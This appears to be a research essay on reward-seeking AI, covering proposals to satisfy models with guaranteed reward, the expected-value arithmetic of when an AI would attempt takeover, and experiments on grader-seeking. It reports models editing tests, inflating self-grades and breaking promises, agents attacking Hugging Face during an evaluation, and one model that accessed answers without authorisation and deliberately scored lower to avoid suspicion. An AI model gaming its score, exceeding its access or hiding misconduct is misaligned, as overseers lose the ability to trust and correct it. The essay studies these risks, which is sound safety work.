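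If the AI values its favourite outcome at 1 and the neutral one at 0, S is worth 0.99 to it. Suppose it believes with probability c that the developers will pay, and that an attempt to take over would succeed with probability p and otherwise bring the neutral outcome. Cooperation is then worth 0.99c and a takeover is worth p, so the AI should cooperate as long as

p < 0.99c

An AI that was 95% sure of payment would need about a 94% chance of success before it rebelled. If it was only 50% sure, a chance just under 50% would be enough.

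Redwood applies this to a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about Alex, an AI that wants reward and sometimes deceives its developers to get it. The developers punish the deceptions they catch, so Alex learns to hide them better, and eventually it takes over. If Alex only wanted the developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1, they could do that after each task and never use the updated model. Alex would then have much less to gain from taking over.

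Desires that sound alike can differ greatly in how much it takes to satisfy them, though. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that an AI that wants high reward in the current episode is only one of several neighbouring types. Another type, which wants influence over the models a company deploys, would take a lot to satisfy. OpenAI notes that a model may seek its grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. A guaranteed score would satisfy only a model that seeks approval for its own sake, and whether current models want reward at all is a separate question.

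An early attempt to use the procedure produced almost no evidence. The author offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 charity donation plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of some cheap thing it wanted more. In one trial it picked the donation, but the offer was flawed because the donation could never be worse than the gamble. In the other, it denied having such hidden preferences.

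Satisfying one desire can also give more influence to a worse one. If 90% of an AI's motivation is an easily satisfied desire and 10% is long-term ambition, Redwood Research expects it to act almost entirely on the ambition once the easily satisfied desire is met. The AI would still be unusually afraid of getting caught, because developers would then stop satisfying that desire. Developers would therefore need good evidence about its other motives, which is harder to get than evidence of the easily satisfied desire.

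The payment might also make the AI lazy, because the desire for reward may be what keeps it working after its program has failed for the tenth time. Further training could restore its effort, but might also cause what Redwood calls "hedonic adaptation", in which the AI stops finding cheap payments satisfying.

### Believing the promise

Both Redwood proposals require an AI to believe people who have great control over its beliefs. The AI could reasonably suspect that its developers had planted its confidence in their promise. To address this, Redwood recommends that developers build a record of keeping such promises, even in experiments. A false promise might work for a while, much as expectation tampering would, but Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that capable AIs will keep learning during deployment and probably discover the lie.

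Even an honest promise of reward is hard to word. In its draft message to a spillway model, Redwood Research guarantees a high score "as long as you faithfully attempt to complete the tasks", but later says that the scoring function gives the maximum unconditionally. If the score depends on a faithful attempt, the model has a reason to look faithful, but if the score is unconditional, the threat of a lower one can't deter the model from anything. Redwood recognises a version of this problem and warns that a model rewarded only for harmless behaviour might aim to look harmless.

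The spillway experimenters suggest promising at least 0.99 instead, so the developers can be truthful and still score the work. That would probably satisfy a model with a mild desire for score. A strict maximiser would still pursue the last 0.01 if it saw no risk in doing so.

### Securing the reward anyway

Even if the agent believes the developers' promise of reward, it may expect more from a takeover, depending on how long it wants the reward to last. As an invented example, suppose that each year there is a 98% chance that the developers continue to provide full reward, and that once they stop, they never resume. A successful takeover would guarantee full reward for the whole period, and a failed one would bring nothing. Suppose also that the agent doesn't discount later years.

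| How long the agent wants reward | Share of full reward it expects from the promise | Chance of success that would justify a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | above 98% |
| 10 years | 90% | above 90% |
| 100 years | 42.5% | above 42.5% |
| 1,000 years | 4.9% | above 4.9% |

The agent trusts the developers equally in every row. For an agent that wants reward for a thousand years, even sincere developers are a poor guarantee, because companies fail and people die. An agent that wants a high score on a task it will finish this afternoon only needs to trust them for the rest of the day. Promises of maximum reward therefore suit the second agent much better. It also has less reason to value the security that a patient wirehead would expand to get.

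Even the second agent might take over if it became powerful enough. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls this "outcome enforcement". If a takeover was 99.9% certain to work and the promise was 98% certain to be kept, an agent that cared only about its score would choose the takeover, however easy its desire was to satisfy. Redwood therefore treats satiation as a measure for AIs that can't yet easily overpower people, and doesn't expect it to work on a vastly superhuman one.

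Until then, a short horizon gives some protection. An AI that cares only about the current episode has few actions in which to seize control, and it might report another copy of itself if doing so earned reward. But this protection weakens as developers assign longer tasks. If an agent wants a high score on the task of running a company for ten years, it has ten years in which to gain from extra power.

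The short horizon may not last, either. Redwood worries that one copy of an AI could adopt a long-term goal, perhaps because somebody gave it a very ambitious task, and pass the goal to other copies through shared notes or memory. Developers would then be making promises to an agent whose desires differ from those of the AI they tested before deployment.

In a discussion of distant incentives, Redwood Research notes that developers control the rewards they give but can't stop someone else from offering to reward the same behaviour later, or to run many copies of the AI under different incentives. A spillway model should therefore ignore scores that its developers haven't approved. Even then, it would have to distinguish their genuine messages from forgeries, because a forger could tell it that its score was no longer guaranteed.

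A spillway model that really wanted only the score its work deserved would have no reason to seize the computer that recorded it. It might still gain by controlling the developers, since they decide how to score the work. If training gave it a slightly different desire, for the recorded number itself, it would have a reason to protect the computer storing that number. The coding experiments can't distinguish these desires, because each would lead the model to write the same cheating program.

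## Do trained AI systems seek reward in this way?

The agents in the formal models guard their reward because the formula they use to judge possible futures was written in terms of reward. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner behaves like a survival agent because its utility is the reward it observes. Developers don't write such a formula for a trained system. They score what a neural network does, and an algorithm adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the scores. The developers then have to find out what the network is aiming for, if anything.

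A trained system would resemble the theory's wireheads only if it sought a high score, altered the scoring process to get one, acted on the wider world for the sake of the score, and kept doing so after the score was secure. A system could do any of these without doing the next, so each needs its own evidence.

### What training strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training with rewards doesn't in general produce an agent that seeks reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can, and each press makes the training algorithm strengthen the computations that led up to it. As the AI puts the trash in the can, its network is probably representing trash, cans and its own movements, so training strengthens routines for recognising trash and moving it. None of those computations need to represent reward.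 Similarly, a person can enjoy pizza with friends, and go back the next week, without ever thinking about the brain's reward circuitry.

Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. It will judge pressing the button by the values it learned in training, which are about trash, and pressing the button puts no trash in the can. It can also predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press again and less interested in trash, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. This is Omohundro's argument for goal stability again, except that the threat to the goal comes from the training algorithm instead of the agent's own edits.

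Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He accepts that such agents can exist. For example, a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward itself, and an AI that happened to press its reward button early in training would learn to press it again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

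He also rejects two common arguments for expecting reward optimizers. One relies on theorems that certain algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. If a drug on the far side of the world were very rewarding, such an algorithm would pass its value back, step by step, to the agent's current location, and the agent would set off to get it. But an agent that explored thoroughly enough to meet the conditions of the theorems would soon kill itself, so we can learn little about real agents from these theorems.

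The other argument, that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it, is inconclusive because agents that want other things can earn the same reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that like red objects. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people mostly pursue other things.

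In a 2023 note, Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly without giving it a planner. Even for these methods, his argument counts more against wireheading than against expansion. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. An AI that cared only about trash could therefore seize the button, guard it and gather resources to keep it, without wireheading.

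### Planners that learn to track reward

In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, contributors reply that a model-free algorithm can produce a system that plans for reward. One gives the example of a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. If the same algorithm trains a network that can see its past rewards, that network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after the move and then switches, without any change to its weights.

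Like Cohen's agent with its unfamiliar video games, the network may use reward only as evidence of what each lever yields. But its only evidence is the record of its rewards. If a third lever falsified that record, the network could not distinguish that lever from one that really yielded reward.

Another contributor cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games, as a system that clearly optimises reward. It searches through possible continuations of the game and favours moves with a high average estimate of winning. That description is fair, but AlphaZero can only make moves on a board, and it models nothing outside the game. It has the planner that the formal models assume, but no knowledge of the machinery that computes its reward.

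A third contributor, a cognitive neuroscientist, expects smarter planners to pursue reward more accurately than people do. The contributor thinks people refuse Nozick's experience machine partly because they estimate reward roughly, and the thought of abandoning their families outweighs a lot of predicted pleasure. The contributor adds that an experience machine must be engineered well to keep running, so an AI that wanted to enter one would first have a lot of planning to do, and any concern it had for people would affect the plan. This supports the idea that a reward-seeker would prepare before tampering, but only for agents that already choose actions by their predicted reward.

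Language models raise a problem that Turner said he hadn't yet analysed. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text that includes discussion of rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. A language model can therefore reason about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and the algorithm can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and a model can pursue it without reasoning about how it serves a further end.

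### Would training leave the goal alone?

Further training could change a reward-seeker's goal. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model that has a long-term goal, knows it is in training, and aims for high reward so that training won't alter the goal. His *crystallization hypothesis* is that this strategy fully preserves the goal. Since the model would already be aiming at what the algorithm rewards, further training could improve its skills, but changing its goal would not increase its reward.

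Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills separate so cleanly. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine continually adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith suspects that the altruist would come to love fine brickwork and be disgusted by bad work, because the tastes and habits that make somebody good at stacking bricks are closely connected to caring about bricks. He also mentions that the altruist might instead emerge wanting only to seize control of the machine.

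The other difficulty, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, would arise even if a model's goals were separate from its skills. A model that seeks reward now so that it can make paperclips later does no better in training than one that does so to make staples, so nothing in training prevents the first goal from changing into the second. If the paperclip model foresees this, it no longer has a reason to seek reward to protect its goal.

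Smaller changes to an AI's goal might matter less. A paperclip maximiser could tolerate becoming a maximiser of blue paperclips, since it would still get paperclips, though it would have to use some resources on paint. It might also try to arrange its thinking so that it performed badly whenever its goal changed, which would make the training algorithm less likely to change the goal. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that wasn't wildly superhuman.

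The same reasoning applies to a model whose long-term goal is to keep its own reward high for centuries. Training would reward this model no more than it rewards the paperclip model, so training wouldn't preserve that goal. But if a model wants high reward only in the current episode, training directly rewards it for pursuing that goal. Carlsmith notes that such a model also saves the effort of reasoning about distant plans and checking for chances to defect. If that saving matters, training would tend to favour the reward-seekers with the least reason to expand.

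That reassurance may be fragile. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* compares the on-episode reward-seeker with one that seeks reward for a broader self, such as every model with the same weights, and notes that their motivations are very similar. A fairly small change in what a model counts as its own reward could therefore give it a much longer horizon.

### Following the grader

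A model that seeks high scores from its *grader*, the process that evaluates its work, behaves just like a model that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about the grader.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had a language model write thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals. In one version of the fictional world, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of Python code, f, while users preferred the alternative. In the other version, they swapped the preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each version, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and calculated

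gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

R is the share of programs that used style f. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't imitate an example. The prompt didn't state the grader's preference, because models often recognise a prompt that does so as a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to want.

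The method needs documents that describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after learning that European law required it, because the model inferred that the leadership must support the law. In the final version, Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models trained to please a known party. It worked well for the one trained to please the grader and the one trained to please OpenAI's leadership, but the one trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. The result still makes small gaps between parties hard to interpret.

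They then tested four *checkpoints*, copies saved at successive stages of training, of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. This training aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. We would expect those gaps to grow too if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The gap in the grader's favour grew clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

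Højmark and colleagues tested a more serious conflict with a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. One version of the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
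|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the higher rate before it had read any documents. So the experiment made a model that usually broke promises keep them, rather than making an honest model dishonest. It did this by convincing the model that the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

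This is good evidence for score-seeking, though it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also assume, without checking broadly, that training on the documents changed only the intended beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from newer models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was representing a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic intervened against an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least some of that reward had depended on tracking the grader.

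*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of the o3 checkpoints. The researchers asked for one kind of number, while a hint in the prompt indicated that a different kind would get more reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version of o3. It also followed the hint when the researchers called the reward a "score" or "grade", but not when they called it a "cost" or "loss". It decoded a hint written in an unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers had told it plainly that they didn't want this and would consider it misaligned.

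The released o3 had gone through safety training, which apparently either reduced score-seeking or hid it, and researchers have had trouble telling which. OpenAI found that by the end of capability training, the model's reasoning about graders was so elaborate in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a hostile commentary on that work, questions whether the published transcripts really show such reasoning. It also includes the reply that the rate of successful reward hacking observed in training remained very low, so a model can evidently reason a great deal about its score but seldom cheat to raise it.

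### Altering the score

Learning systems sometimes tamper with how they are scored when they get the chance. In DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), agents that should have been watering tomatoes learned to step on a square that made every tomato look watered. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways. The models then rewrote their own reward function, though in well under 1% of trials.

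*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a study from November 2025, made tampering much easier. It used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The researchers trained each model for 500 rounds under three sets of rules. Under the control rules, an outside check of the model's answer determined the reward. Under the "honest" rules, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside check still determined the reward. Under the "selfgrade" rules, the model's own grade was the reward.

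When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 under the control rules. *Grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

Decoupling the grade from the reward reduced inflation to around zero or below on the other two tasks, but only to about 0.55 on summaries. More than half of the inflation on summaries was therefore ordinary overconfidence, which the models showed even when a high grade did not increase their reward. The researchers conclude that decoupling removes the immediate incentive for models of this size to inflate their grades, but warn that a more capable model might do so anyway, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

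These results support the claim that training can teach a model to corrupt its score, but they are weak evidence that the model wanted to. The training algorithm strengthened whatever preceded a high reward, and under the selfgrade rules, a grade of 1 always brought a reward of 1. A model could learn to write "1" as a habit, without predicting anything, which is how Turner describes the effect of reward. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, and the researchers suggest that capable models may treat real work and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing extra under those rules, so Mistral may have just kept the arithmetic skills it already had.

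The study also includes a proof that manipulation earns more reward than honest work under certain conditions. Suppose manipulation always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest work brings at most r on average, where r is below 1. An agent that works for one step and then returns to manipulation loses at least 1 − r. If r is 0.6, as for the office robot's cleaning, the agent loses at least 0.4 for each step of work, whatever the discount factor. The proof assumes that manipulation is available in every state, so the agent has a reason to wirehead but no need to protect its ability to do so. The proof therefore doesn't show that the agent has any reason to expand.

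Redwood Research produced a clearer case of tampering in two much larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. It trained them on coding tasks that rewarded passing tests, without supervising how the models passed. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to the models from before and after this training. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

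The documents in that experiment never mentioned editing tests, so practice altering the score seems to have made the models more inclined to satisfy the grader's preferences in general, including its preferences about code. The effect was smaller in Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can also lead to broader misalignment, in behaviour that has little to do with scores. Højmark and colleagues cite this result as evidence that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. They add that inoculation prompting partly prevents the effect. Broader misalignment could make a model more dangerous in many ways, but it isn't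 in itself evidence that the model will seize resources to protect a score.

### Reaching outside the task

A model that edits a test file stays inside the environment its developers gave it, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

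This is the strongest evidence here that AI systems will act on the wider world for the sake of a score. Hugging Face wasn't part of the agents' assigned task, and understanding the scorer was useful to them because they wanted to pass. But the evidence doesn't show why they wanted to pass. An agent can want to pass because it values the score, because it has learned never to give up on a task, or because passing serves some other goal. METR also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and it describes those tools as often unreliable.

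The finding is also not evidence of long-term expansion, since an agent that wants only to pass its current test could have the same motive. In the theory, a wirehead fortifies its position because it might lose its reward later, but these agents were still trying to find out how to get their reward.

### After the score is secure

None of these experiments tests whether a model keeps acquiring resources, or even keeps defending itself, once it has secured its score. The models that graded their own work could give themselves a 1 in every round, and nobody threatened to stop them. For the o3 checkpoints, the task ended when they submitted a program or a number.

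Højmark and colleagues describe an episode from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos that comes closest to a model guarding its score. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But it did this before anyone had graded its work, and a single episode can't show whether it would have protected its score afterwards.

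The o3 checkpoints were far less careful. In the toy environment, the researchers warned the model that people would read its reasoning if it broke the instructions. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint anyway, and in some cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff. One commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thinks this suggests that the model cares only about reward in the current episode. The commenter argues that a model with long-term plans would avoid such an obvious trap, because its developers might respond by training away the motive.

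Another participant in that discussion disagrees. They argue that developers rarely do expensive retraining just because a model misbehaved in a toy test, so a model with long-term plans might correctly decide that misbehaving there carried little risk. The model might also have started seeking reward to serve a distant goal, then continued from habit because it worked so well. The same participant doubts that this o3 checkpoint was pursuing any coherent long-term goal, since it wasn't capable of long tasks. But the disagreement shows that we can infer little about a model's time horizon from its reward seeking.

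Ordinary training gives a model no direct practice at protecting its reward. Once an episode ends and the training algorithm has used the reward, the model can no longer change it. A model would have to come to care about protecting its reward some other way, perhaps from text it had read, from tasks long enough for it to lose a reward it had already earned, or from a broader notion of which rewards are its own.

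Researchers could test this directly by giving a model full marks early in a long simulated task and leaving it with time, tools and spare resources. They could lead one copy to believe that a later audit might cancel the marks, and another to believe that the marks were final. If only the first copy interfered with the audit, it would be guarding its score. To find out whether it would also expand, they would have to let it keep reducing the risk of losing the marks by taking more resources, and see where it stopped.
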